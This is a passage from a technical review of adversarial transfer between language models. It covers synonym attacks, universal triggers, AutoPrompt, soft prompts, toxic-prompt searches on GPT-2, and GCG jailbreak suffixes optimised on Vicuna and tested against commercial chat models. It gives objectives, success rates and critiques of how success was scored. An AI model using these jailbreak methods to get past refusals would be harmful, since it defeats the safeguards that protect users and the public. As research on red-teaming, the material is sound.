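Dataset artifacts are a plausible cause of transfer because entailment data contain many of them, but they explain the difference between the tasks poorly. Yuan and colleagues' rules, rebuilt for SNLI, fooled three models that were not used to make them 68% to 74% of the time. One was XLNet, a pretrained network, so the protection that BERT had on news was nearly absent. But hypotheses alone reveal fewer labels in MultiNLI than in SNLI, so if artifacts drove transfer, MultiNLI should have lost much less. Li, Ma and colleagues also aimed mainly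 at the premises, which would leave the label-revealing words in the hypothesis untouched. Reviews, too, contain words linked to labels, such as "toilet" and "bathroom".

Changed labels may better explain the difference between the tasks. Entailment depends on exact wording: if a child in a red hat is running, "a kid is running" follows, but "a girl is running" does not. When Li, Ma and colleagues asked people to label altered texts, their accuracy fell by 20 points on MultiNLI and by 6 on IMDB. Subtracting these losses from the models' losses leaves about 8 and 7 points, so the difference between the tasks nearly disappears. The subtraction is crude, since people labelled only 100 altered texts per dataset. Changed labels explain less of the difference in Jin and colleagues' study. People gave altered texts their original label in 85% of cases on SNLI and 92% on short film reviews, a difference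 of 7 points, while the models' losses differed by 23.

Length probably accounts for some of the rest. An SNLI hypothesis has 8 words on average and an IMDB review has 215. To attack BERT, TextFooler changed one or two words of the hypothesis but about 13 words of the review, which left the target model about 200 unchanged words. Neither study tested transfer on one-sentence reviews, which would separate the effect of length from that of the task.

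Stricter filtering reverses the comparison. For *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of attacked texts, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) discarded examples that didn't transfer between their source models, changed more than 15% of the words, or led people to a different label. This removed 97.6% of TextFooler's successful examples on MultiNLI and 90.6% on sentiment, and three of the four other word-level attacks also lost more on MultiNLI.

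### Does the ranking hold for universal triggers?

Wallace and colleagues' trigger words lowered the accuracy of Decomposable Attention on SNLI almost equally whether it used GloVe or ELMo. If the ranking held for triggers, ELMo should have protected the model, because it reads characters and so changes the tokenization. The SNLI results fit the ranking only in that architecture mattered more than embedding.

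On SQuAD, which change reduces transfer the most depends on how success is calculated. With the four question types weighted equally, triggers from the simple BiDAF model succeeded 16% of the time on the character-based BiDAF, 17% on QANet and 23% on the ELMo version, so switching to characters reduced transfer the most, consistent with the ranking. After subtracting the success rate of the bare answer, the gain is 6 points on QANet and 11 to 13 on the other two, so changing the architecture reduced transfer the most.

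Tokenization may matter less for triggers than for synonym swaps because the two attacks use different kinds of words. Many synonym swaps insert rare words, which a word model may not recognise. Models recognise ordinary words like "nobody" and "because" whether they read words, word pieces or characters, so a trigger built from them is less likely to fail when the tokenization changes.

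## Prompts searched on one pretrained language model and used on another

In most of the cases so far, the source and target models had learned a task from the same labelled examples. Before fine-tuning, a pretrained language model has learned only to predict words in ordinary text. It has never seen "nobody" next to the label "contradiction", so the habits of SNLI's crowd workers can't explain a prompt that works on two such models. These models did learn from similar text, however. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, RoBERTa from both plus news and web pages, and GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, from 40 GB of web pages.

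The search for a prompt still needs examples of the desired answer, and a quirk of those examples can end up in the prompt.

### A trigger for GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues searched for a six-token trigger that makes GPT-2 write racist text. A generator doesn't choose from a list of labels, and no single sentence would be a natural continuation of every input, so they aimed at a kind of content. With $Y$ a set of racist sentences, $x$ a user's input and $s$ the trigger, they minimised

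$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Y,\;x\sim D}\;\sum_{i}\log\big(1-p(y_i\mid s,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)$$

Each term shrinks as the model gives the next token of the racist sentence a higher probability. At first they used racist tweets for $Y$ and other tweets for $x$. Thirty racist sentences they wrote themselves, used without any user input, worked about as well.

Wallace and colleagues searched for the trigger on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, then also tested it on the 345-million version. They labelled 100 texts from each model by hand and found explicitly racist statements in 63 from the smaller model and 58 from the larger one. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be chance. As a control, they prompted with only the word in the trigger that names an ethnic group, and 2 of 100 texts were explicitly racist. Replacing that word in the full trigger with the name of another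 group still produced racist text, so the other tokens account for much of the effect.

The counts are rough. Wallace and colleagues call the labelling highly subjective, and their four categories for the smaller model add up to 110%. The texts also came from the trigger alone, with no user input after it, so the counts don't measure how universal the trigger is.

The result is narrow evidence about transfer because it concerns one trigger and one family of models, and the two models share their training text, tokenization and basic design. Both explanations of transfer predict success here, so the result can't be used to choose between them.

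### The same search, used to draw out facts

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the trigger search to get correct answers out of masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a blank. To ask what kind of music Hall Overton plays, the prompt gives his name, then a few trigger tokens, then the blank. The search looks for tokens that make the model fill in the right word. Each relation, such as "plays this music" or "was born in", gets its own tokens, which stay the same for every person or thing asked about.

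The search ranks and tests candidate tokens as the trigger search does, differing only in its target, which is the correct answer and changes from fact to fact. The resulting prompts aren't strictly universal triggers, because they don't cause errors, but they are the same kind of object and raise the same question about transfer. The later search for suffixes to attack chat models builds on this method.

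On a standard collection of facts covering 41 relations, BERT-base answered correctly 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts and 31.1% for handwritten ones. For an athlete's position, the handwritten prompt was "plays in ... position", while AutoPrompt's was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but contains mostly sports terms.

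Shin and colleagues excluded proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training facts from their prompts, so that a prompt could not simply contain the answer. But they acknowledge that when some answers are much more common than others, the prompts often just make the most common one more likely.

### Fifteen models

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, ran AutoPrompt on 15 models and tested each model's prompts on the others. The models are of three types: those that fill in blanks (BERT, RoBERTa and their relatives), those that write from left to right (GPT-2), and those that read a whole text before writing their answer (BART and T5). To make the scores comparable, the researchers kept only facts whose answer is a single token in every model's vocabulary, which left 25,358 test facts.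 All prompts had five tokens.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ten of the target models, and the average for all fifteen.

| Target model | Prompts searched on the target itself | Prompts searched on BERT-base | Handwritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.1 | 50.1 | 34.8 |
| BERT-large | 49.5 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| DistilBERT | 29.8 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.6 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
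| BART-base | 39.6 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| T5-small | 31.4 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| T5-large | 42.0 | 32.3 | 28.2 |
| GPT-2 (117M) | 11.4 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2-large | 12.9 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2-XL | 15.4 | 18.3 | 17.0 |
| *Average of all 15* | 32.6 | 26.9 | 22.0 |

Prompts searched on BERT lose almost nothing on BERT-large. On T5-large, which differs from BERT in architecture, tokenization and training text, they score 77% as high as T5-large's own prompts. They score 4.7% on GPT-2, where GPT-2's own prompts reach only 11.4%. On the two largest GPT-2 models, BERT's prompts beat the models' own, so the search evidently works badly on left-to-right models, and the scores of their own prompts are a poor estimate of the best achievable.

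Prompts didn't always transfer well between closely related models either. The T5 models were trained on the same text, but prompts from T5-large scored 26.6% on T5-base and 11.9% on T5-small, while prompts from BERT-base scored 29.3% and 15.8%. Across all the models, the loss in transfer grew with the size of the source model (a correlation of 0.6), which Rakotonirina and colleagues say they can't clearly explain.

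They don't give a base transfer rate, but one of their side experiments comes close to measuring one. They took 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starts, searched for prompts on 24 of them and tested the prompts on the last. With the most promising prompt for each relation, the last copy answered 39.4% correctly. These copies ignore capital letters, so this figure can't be compared with the 50.1% in the table, and they report no score for prompts searched on the last copy itself.

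#### How much of this is just the commonest answer?

Prompts searched on BERT-base score 26.9% on average when BERT-base itself is included, the same as a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation. On the fourteen models not used in the search, the prompts average 25.2%, slightly below the baseline.

The prompts may still have transferred to some extent. The baseline requires knowing the most common answers in advance, and a random prompt would score close to zero. On the fourteen unseen models, the prompts also beat handwritten ones, which average 21.1%. But a prompt could reach such a score by conveying the most common answer instead of the question, and some seem to do this. One prompt for religion reads "dynasty mosques helped peacefully spread", which would make any model trained on English more likely to answer "Islam". A prompt for place of death, found on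 a GPT-2 model, contains "(Paris and".

If much of the success comes from such hints, the prompt is carrying a dataset artifact, and the target model only needs to know English to respond to it. Counting how many of the correct answers were also the most common ones would show how large this effect is.

### Searching on two models at once

AutoPrompt proposes candidate tokens and then chooses the best of them. Rakotonirina and colleagues used a different model for each step, calling the proposer the generator and the chooser the evaluator. With BERT-base as generator and T5-large as evaluator, the average over all fifteen models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%. The new prompts did better than those found with BERT alone on every model outside the BERT family. On T5-large they reached 44.5%, compared with 42.0% for prompts found with T5-large alone.

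The average includes the two models used in the search. On the other thirteen, the average rose from 24.7% to 27.4%. On a harder set of facts, which excludes those a model can guess from a name, the fifteen-model average rose from 19.9% to 21.7%.

Other pairs made little difference or lowered the average. BERT-base with GPT-2-medium as evaluator averaged 27.0%, about the same as BERT-base alone. T5-large with GPT-2-medium averaged 16.0%, below the 18.9% for T5-large alone. In a further test with BERT-base as generator, most of the evaluators tried did better than BERT-base evaluating its own candidates. The generator matters more than the evaluator, probably because the evaluator can choose only from the candidates the generator produces.

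Transfer between newer models also depends on which two models are paired. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports tests of chess-puzzle prompts that were optimized for one model and then used on others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Scores improved in 31 of 49 pairs, got worse in 16 and didn't change in two. Only one source model's prompt helped all seven of the other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

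### What the more portable prompts look like

Rakotonirina and colleagues compared the BERT-base prompts with the more portable ones from BERT-base and T5-large. They found that the more portable prompts were further in meaning from handwritten English, the opposite of what they had expected.

The share of real words was a better guide to portability. In BERT-base's prompts, 81.7% of the strings between spaces or punctuation marks were English words, compared with 86.0% in the portable prompts. BERT's prompt for where something is located includes "slalomgraphers", which its search assembled from word pieces. Another model may split that string into different pieces and so receive a different prompt. But prompts from the pair of BERT-base and GPT-2-medium had even more real words, 88.6%, and were hardly more portable than BERT's. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), irrelevant prompts that steer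 one chat model generally failed on others, although they presumably consist of real words too, since another language model writes them.

There is also weak evidence that the portable prompts depend less on word order. Shuffling reduced accuracy on BERT-base to 11.5% for both sets, from 41.1% for the portable prompts and 50.1% for BERT's own. The portable prompts kept a larger share of their accuracy (28% against 23%) only because they started lower. Deleting single tokens showed a somewhat clearer difference. BERT's own prompts held much of their information in the last token, while the portable ones spread it a little more evenly.

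How much token order matters also varies by model. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) compares optimized prompts with the natural prompts they imitate. The optimized prompts were less sensitive to order on Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, somewhat more sensitive on Mistral, and about equally sensitive on Vicuna. According to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), optimized prompts consist mostly of nouns and punctuation, and their tokens are rarer in the training data than those of natural prompts. Models may differ more in how they represent rare tokens than common ones, which would be another reason prompts transfer poorly, though neither study tested this.

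### Why soft prompts don't move

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors given to the model in place of token embeddings. Gradient descent can adjust these vectors freely, which helps on the source model. Averaged over the fifteen models, soft prompts got 43.4% of the facts right, against 32.6% for AutoPrompt.

Soft prompts, which are made of vectors rather than tokens, can't simply be moved to another model. Using one requires access to the target model's internals, since an ordinary text interface doesn't accept vectors. The vectors must also have the right length, and BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token while BERT-large uses 1,024. Even when the lengths match, the numbers mean different things in different models. Suppose model A stores "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), while model B stores them the other way round. Both models can be equally good, but a soft prompt at (0.9, 0.1)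 is close to "cat" in A and close to "dog" in B. A prompt made of tokens avoids this problem because each model looks up the tokens in its own embedding table.

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested soft prompts across seven models with vectors of the same length. The prompts scored 41% to 48% on their source models and under 5% on nearly all others. The exceptions were transfers between a distilled model and the model it imitates, which scored 12% to 41%, probably because the distilled model started from the other's embeddings. Replacing each prompt vector with the nearest token didn't help, and cut BERT-base's score from 48.3% to 1.2%. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) extends the test to soft-prompt attacks on larger models.

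In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Su, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to convert soft prompts for RoBERTa into soft prompts for T5. When they trained it on laptop reviews, the converted prompts also worked for other sentiment tasks, with accuracy between 58% and 89%, but converted prompts for natural language inference did no better than random vectors. The network had apparently learned a mapping for one type of task rather than a general mapping between the two models' spaces.

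Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, needed no such training. They described each vector by its cosine similarity to 8,192 words in both models' vocabularies, then searched for a vector in the target model with the same similarities. In the example above, the soft prompt has a similarity of 0.99 with "cat" and 0.11 with "dog", and the matching vector in model B is (0.1, 0.9).

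| Source → target | Moved directly | Moved by similarities | Tuned on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base → BERT-base | 0.1% | 31.3% | 50.6% |
| BERT-base → RoBERTa-base | 0.1% | 17.7% | 46.2% |

The better the similarities matched, the more accurate the target model became. This supports one version of the shared-representations idea, that models partly agree on how words relate to one another even though their coordinates have nothing in common. Prompts from large source models again transferred worst, and those from RoBERTa-large scored only 3% to 12% on other models. On ALBERT, prompts made using BERT-base and RoBERTa-base together scored one to two points higher than those from the better of the two alone.

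### From GPT-2 to a proprietary model

The models above are all open, so a researcher could have searched on any of them directly. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) took prompts they had found by searching on GPT-2-large and tried them on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only through a text interface.

One study took toxic comments that people had posted under online articles and, for each, searched for a short prompt that GPT-2 would complete with exactly that comment. The prompt could not share any token with the comment. The search modifies AutoPrompt's by averaging linear estimates of a swap's effect made at several random tokens, instead of using only the estimate made at the current token. It does this because a linear estimate gets less accurate as the new token gets farther from the one where the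 estimate was made. For three-token comments, counting only those for which at least one method found a prompt, the modified search succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2, against 29% for AutoPrompt's.

Jones and colleagues tested transfer with 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with a two-token toxic comment. GPT-3 began its answer with the same token for 50 of them and gave the identical comment for 4. By the researchers' own reading, 21 of its answers were toxic. Toxicity is the better measure of transfer, because identical wording is too strict a test. For example, one prompt about a politician led GPT-2 to "child murderer" and GPT-3 to "baby killer".

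These prompts are also not universal, since each is tied to a single output and used without a user's text. Some of the prompts the search finds are the beginnings of stock phrases. GPT-2 completes "winners and" with "losers", as would almost any model trained on enough English. If many of the hundred were like this, the shared first tokens are weak evidence of a shared weakness. A control with random prompts would show how often GPT-3 matches GPT-2, or produces toxic text, without any search, but Jones and colleagues report none.

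## Suffixes optimized on Vicuna and tried on commercial chat models

A pretrained model such as GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives. A chat model is trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, so an attacker also has to get past the refusal. In June 2023 it was doubtful that a search over tokens could do this. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) took the search that Jones and colleagues had used on GPT-2 and tried to make models produce a given toxic phrase in the middle of a conversation. It succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, an open model from Meta, but only 8% on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues expected a better search to succeed, because in other tests the searches had missed working inputs that brute force had shown to exist.

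In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for suffixes on Vicuna and a related model. A suffix is a universal trigger added after a user's request and meant to stop a chat model from refusing. They reported that their suffixes also worked on commercial chat models whose parameters they had never seen.

### What the suffix search inherited

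The search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), descends from the trigger search. Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradients to rank letter swaps, and Wallace and colleagues turned that ranking into a search for universal triggers. Shin and colleagues describe AutoPrompt's search as a variant of the trigger search, and Zou and colleagues call GCG a simple extension of AutoPrompt that changes how it picks the token to replace. The change made no difference on Vicuna, where a single suffix from either search worked on 98% of 100 requests that the search had not used. On Llama 2 Chat, which is harder to attack, AutoPrompt's suffix worked on 35% and GCG's on 84%.

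The target answer differs more from earlier work. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues had aimed for a set of racist sentences. Zou and colleagues instead aimed for an opening in which the model agrees to help. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target for a universal suffix, because it fits only one request and is just one of many ways to answer it. Once a chat model has begun to agree, it tends to carry on. Carlini and colleagues had seen the same with harmful openings, and people who wrote jailbreaks (prompts that get a chat model past its refusals) by hand already relied on it.

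Let $x_j$ be a request, $a_j$ an agreeing opening for it, and $p_k$ the probabilities that source model $k$ assigns. The search looks for the suffix $s$ that solves

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{k}\sum_{j}-\log p_k\big(a_j\mid x_j\oplus s\big)$$

where $\oplus$ now puts the suffix after the request. The sum over requests makes the suffix universal, and the sum over source models is meant to make it transfer. Both have precedents in the trigger work, which averaged the loss over inputs and, for SNLI, the gradients of two models. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that each ingredient existed in a similar form and credit the combination.

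Transfer between chat models also avoids an ambiguity found in transfer between SNLI models. Adding "nobody" to an SNLI hypothesis may change the correct label, so two models can agree on the new answer because both are right. But as Zou and colleagues point out, no added text should make a chat model give harmful instructions. A suffix that works on two chat models has therefore exposed a mistake in both, provided the scoring counts only answers that really are harmful.

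### The transfer experiment

Zou and colleagues optimized three suffixes. They used two sizes of Vicuna for two of them, and added two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model based on LLaMA, for the third. They then tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests not used in the optimization. The requests came from AdvBench, a collection that an uncensored language model wrote from human examples. The target models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 (the smaller "Instant" version) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2. Stronger models have long since replaced all of them. The table shows attack success rates.

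| What the model receives | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
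| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success if any of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Transfer to GPT-3.5 was strong, and transfer to Claude 2 hardly existed. The 2.1% in the last row is 8 requests out of 388.

When Guanaco was added to the source models, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 and fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Either change may come from differences between individual suffixes rather than from Guanaco, because the comparison is between one suffix and the better of two others. On SQuAD, two "where" triggers from similar searches differed fivefold in success rate on the same target model.

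Zou and colleagues also report 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in their overview of the results, and "up to 84%" for both models in their introduction. They attribute the overview's figures to suffixes found on Vicuna alone, but in the table those suffixes reach about 34% on each model, and only the any-of-four count comes close to the overview's figures. The table states its conditions, so its figures of 86.6% and 46.9% are safer, and they don't match the claim of over 50% on GPT-4.

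### One try or several

The last row counts a request as broken if any of the three short suffixes or the long one that joins them works. (Zou and colleagues call this an ensemble, but the term refers to the counting, not the source models.) This row is the right one for judging the danger from an attacker who can try again. The single-suffix rows are better for judging how much two models have in common, because even a weak effect adds up over several attempts.

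Trying several suffixes helps more when they break different requests. On GPT-4, the better Vicuna suffix worked on 34.5% of requests, the Vicuna-and-Guanaco suffix on 29.1% and the long suffix on 24.2%. If those successes were independent, at least one of the three would work on 1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758 = 65% of requests. The actual figure is 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix included, so the suffixes mostly broke the same requests. On PaLM-2, the same calculation gives 63%, close to the actual 66.0%.

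The PaLM-2 column isn't comparable with the others, however, because PaLM-2 had more chances per request. Zou and colleagues left its random sampling on, collected eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful, whereas the GPT and Claude models gave one fixed answer. If every answer had the same chance $p$ of being harmful, at least one of the eight would be harmful with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, and the 36.1% for a single suffix would correspond to a $p$ of only 5.4%. But requests surely differ, and if some always succeed and the rest never do, the rate per answer could be as high as 36%. In the last row of the PaLM-2 column, a request had up to 32 chances to succeed.

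Later researchers have counted successes even more generously. *SALSA* (2026) counts an attack as successful if any of 100 tries works. By that measure, an earlier suffix generator's success rate on GPT-4o rises from 1% to 22% when Vicuna and Guanaco are added to its source models.

### What the baselines take away

GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any attack, and with 13.1% when the user told it to start with "Sure, here's". The suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco raised compliance 16 percentage points more than that instruction did on GPT-4, and 42 points more on GPT-3.5.

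Zou and colleagues report success rates near 100% on several open models not used in the search. On one of them, Pythia, the same "Sure, here's" baseline instruction did just as well, so the suffix's success there shows only that Pythia seldom refuses.

The comparison lacks a control suffix of random tokens. On SNLI, random words accounted for part of the damage that trigger words did to ELECTRA. Any long string of nonsense might likewise make a chat model less likely to refuse, which would look like transfer.

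Two of the most striking demonstrations relied on more than the suffix, and the table includes neither. For GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. The printed example of Claude 2 complying depended on a preparatory exchange that a person had written.

The test requests also overlap. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, note that 25 of the original AdvBench requests contain the word "bomb". The 388 test requests therefore amount to fewer than 388 independent tests, and many of them resemble requests used in the search.

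### How refusals were scored

Zou and colleagues define a success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request and say that judging this may require a person. Their work also uses a cruder automatic rule. As Meade and colleagues describe it, an answer counts as a success unless it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The list includes "illegal" and "unethical", so the rule can miss a harmful answer that mentions the law. It can also count a harmless answer as a success. Meade and colleagues print an answer from Starling, an open chat model, to a request about shoplifting with a suffix attached. The model gives tips for avoiding theft, and the printed part contains no refusal phrase.

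Later studies found that errors in matching refusal phrases mostly inflate the success rate. According to *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), this rule agreed with human judges about 80% of the time and counted 23% of harmless answers as successful attacks. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked two small open models directly. The attack succeeded 93.3% of the time on one model and 68.7% on the other when judged by refusal phrases, but 62.6% and 39.9% when judged by GPT-4o. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that the results of refusal-phrase matching correlate poorly with human judgement.

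It is hard to say how far this lowers the 2023 figures. If the same share of successes held up as in the test by Tan and colleagues, the 86.6% on GPT-3.5 would fall to between 50% and 58%, still far above the baselines. But the share probably varies by model. Claude and PaLM-2 scored zero on the request alone, which suggests that the rule rarely misreads an ordinary refusal. It misreads confused answers more often, so the error should be largest where a suffix confuses the model. This may be true of GPT-4, which Zou and colleagues saw respond to the long suffix by asking what the user meant.

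The success rate on GPT-4 was much lower under stricter scoring. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), where another language model judged the answers, suffixes found on Vicuna worked 4% of the time on GPT-4. The fuller table in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives 47% for GPT-3.5. Scoring may not explain the whole drop on GPT-4, because Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI may have changed its models in the meantime.

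### Overfitting and readable suffixes

Zou and colleagues kept the suffix from each search that had the lowest loss on the source models, but that suffix need not transfer best. The search may first find tokens that many chat models respond to, and later lower the loss by fitting quirks of the source models' weights. This would be ordinary overfitting, with the suffix as the trained model and the source models as the training data.

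The SQuAD triggers showed this kind of conflict, since searching on two copies of BiDAF weakened them on BiDAF but strengthened most of them on other models. If suffixes behave the same way, they could have transferred better than the table shows.

Some suffixes contain readable fragments. Part of one resembles an instruction about how to begin the answer, which is roughly what the search optimized for. Zou and colleagues have the impression that searching on more requests and more models makes such fragments more common. An instruction in English would transfer to any model that reads English. This can explain only part of the transfer, because the "Sure, here's" instruction had so little effect on the commercial models.

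### Vicuna as a copy of ChatGPT

The suffixes broke GPT-4 and Claude 2 less often than the older GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. Zou and colleagues warn that this may not mean safety training was improving. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5 (distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another). A suffix found on Vicuna could therefore be expected to work best on GPT-3.5, and the other models might look safer than they are only because nobody had searched for suffixes on copies of them.

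The table supports this only in part. The better Vicuna suffix worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 leads by just 6 points after subtracting the rates for the request alone. The gap is wide only for the suffix also optimized on Guanaco and for the combined suffixes. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT outputs also doesn't explain why the suffix optimized on more models did so much better on Claude 1.

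Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and testing whether suffixes found on them work better. A higher success rate would not be conclusive by itself, because fine-tuning may change how easy the source model is to attack as well as which model it resembles. Later researchers tested the idea with tighter controls.

In *Snare* (2026), which compared three open source models, suffixes from Llama 3 8B transferred better to other architectures than those from Vicuna.

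Zou and colleagues mention another possible reason for Claude's low rates, a filter on the chat website that seemed to block some texts before the model saw them. The API didn't have this filter, and the fixed sampling in the main experiment suggests that they used the API. The filter therefore probably explains little of Claude's low rates in the table.

Distillation from ChatGPT cannot explain why the suffixes transferred to Claude and PaLM-2 at all. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer is to be expected between any language models trained on similar text. This is plausible but does not account for the differences between models. All five commercial models were probably trained on much of the same web text, yet the any-of-four rate ranges from 2.1% to 86.6%. Something other than the pretraining text must matter, and refusal training is an obvious candidate.

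Both suggestions attribute transfer to shared training data, though not to dataset artifacts like those in SNLI, where a single word is associated with a label. A model that learns to answer like another model may also come to represent requests the way that model does, so transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 fits both the shared-data and the shared-representation explanations.

### Arguments from triggers and arguments from images

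Zou and colleagues cite text research as evidence that transfer happens, including the trigger that Wallace and colleagues moved from a smaller to a larger GPT-2 and the prompts that Jones and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to a commercial model. Their explanations for transfer come from image research, where they consider it well established that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. For a general theory, they cite Tramèr and colleagues, who derived conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between linear models, and the work of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features.

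They also argue from image research that filters in front of chat models will probably fail, because attackers have defeated every detector of altered images. The most effective known defence is to train a model on attacks against it. This tends to make image classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs, and they leave open whether it would also make chat models less capable.

The analogy between images and text has limits, some of which Zou and colleagues name. Anyone can see a suffix, but a person may not notice that an image has been altered. Some suffixes are also partly readable, unlike the changes to an image, which mean nothing to a person.

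The strongest evidence about causes in the 2019 trigger work came from counting words in the SNLI data. The equivalent data for a commercial chat model would be the examples its developers used to teach it when to refuse. Those are private, so outsiders cannot make the same count.

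## Repeating the suffix experiment on thirteen open models

Developers of open models usually publish at least the method of their refusal training, unlike the companies behind commercial chat models. In 2024, Meade and colleagues reran the best setups from the Vicuna experiment against 13 open chat models. The title of their paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, refers to universality across models. In their tests, the triggers were still fairly universal across inputs, which is the usual sense of the term.

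Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization for safety, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. They were two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling. The other seven were Koala, MPT, OpenChat, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco.

The researchers searched for suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone, on both sizes of Vicuna together, and on both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco together. Because a single search may succeed by luck, they ran three for each setup, which gave nine suffixes.

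### A stricter measure of success

The 2023 figures depended on a list of refusal phrases. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard instead, a classifier model that labels an answer as harmful or harmless, and they reported only what the suffix added:

$$\text{gain} = \max\big(0,\; \text{success rate with suffix} - \text{success rate without}\big)$$

The subtraction matters because some chat models comply without any attack. Without a suffix, Koala gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests, and Guanaco-7B to 16%. Setting negative gains to zero slightly favours the attack. If one suffix adds 8 points and another removes 8, the average gain is 4 instead of 0.

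Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct a bad judge's errors, though. Suppose a model refuses all 100 requests without a suffix. With a suffix attached, it gives 10 harmful answers, 30 confused but harmless ones, and 60 refusals. Matching refusal phrases gives a gain of 40 points, while a perfect classifier gives 10. The error remains because the suffix causes the confused answers, so they are absent from the baseline.

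Checking for refusal phrases is even less reliable on models that reason before answering. Tan and colleagues found that the reasoning text of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely contains the listed phrases, so they relied on GPT-4o to judge whether attacks succeeded. By that measure, suffixes found by searching directly on the model succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests and 12% of requests for harmful code.

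Meade and colleagues made their test easier than the 2023 one in one respect, by trying each suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to find it. They also cut answers off after 64 tokens, about 50 words, so Llama Guard could have missed harm that would have come later. They did not check whether the harmful answers would have been useful to an attacker.

To check their code, they repeated part of the 2023 experiment on four open models, using the old refusal-phrase rule, and got similar success rates with the suffixes. A faulty search program is therefore unlikely to explain why their main results look so different.

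### Where the suffixes worked

Suffixes from two of the three setups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. Transfer to OpenChat-3.5-7B failed. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta, the mean gain was zero. These three models gave no harmful answers to AdvBench requests without a suffix, so a gain of zero means all nine suffixes failed on all 25 requests.

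Meade and colleagues also tested whether suffixes found on a preference-optimized model would work better on others of that kind. They searched on each of the six such models alone and on three pairs, again three times each. No setup produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat differ mainly in size, but suffixes from one didn't work on the other. The only suffixes that worked on either model were some of those searched for on that same model.

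Many of these suffixes failed even on the models used to find them. The three found on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of them got no harmful answers, so the third must have succeeded on three of the 25 requests. When the researchers searched for suffixes on both Llama models together, two of the three they found failed on both.

### Preference optimization against fine-tuning alone

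Some developers have tried to make a model safe by fine-tuning it on example answers, without comparisons. Meade and colleagues tested several such models, including three they made from the base version of Llama 2 7B. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers when no suffix was added, averaged over five sets of harmful requests.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers, no suffix |
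|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | preference optimization | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-beta | preference optimization | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | imitating Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.2% |
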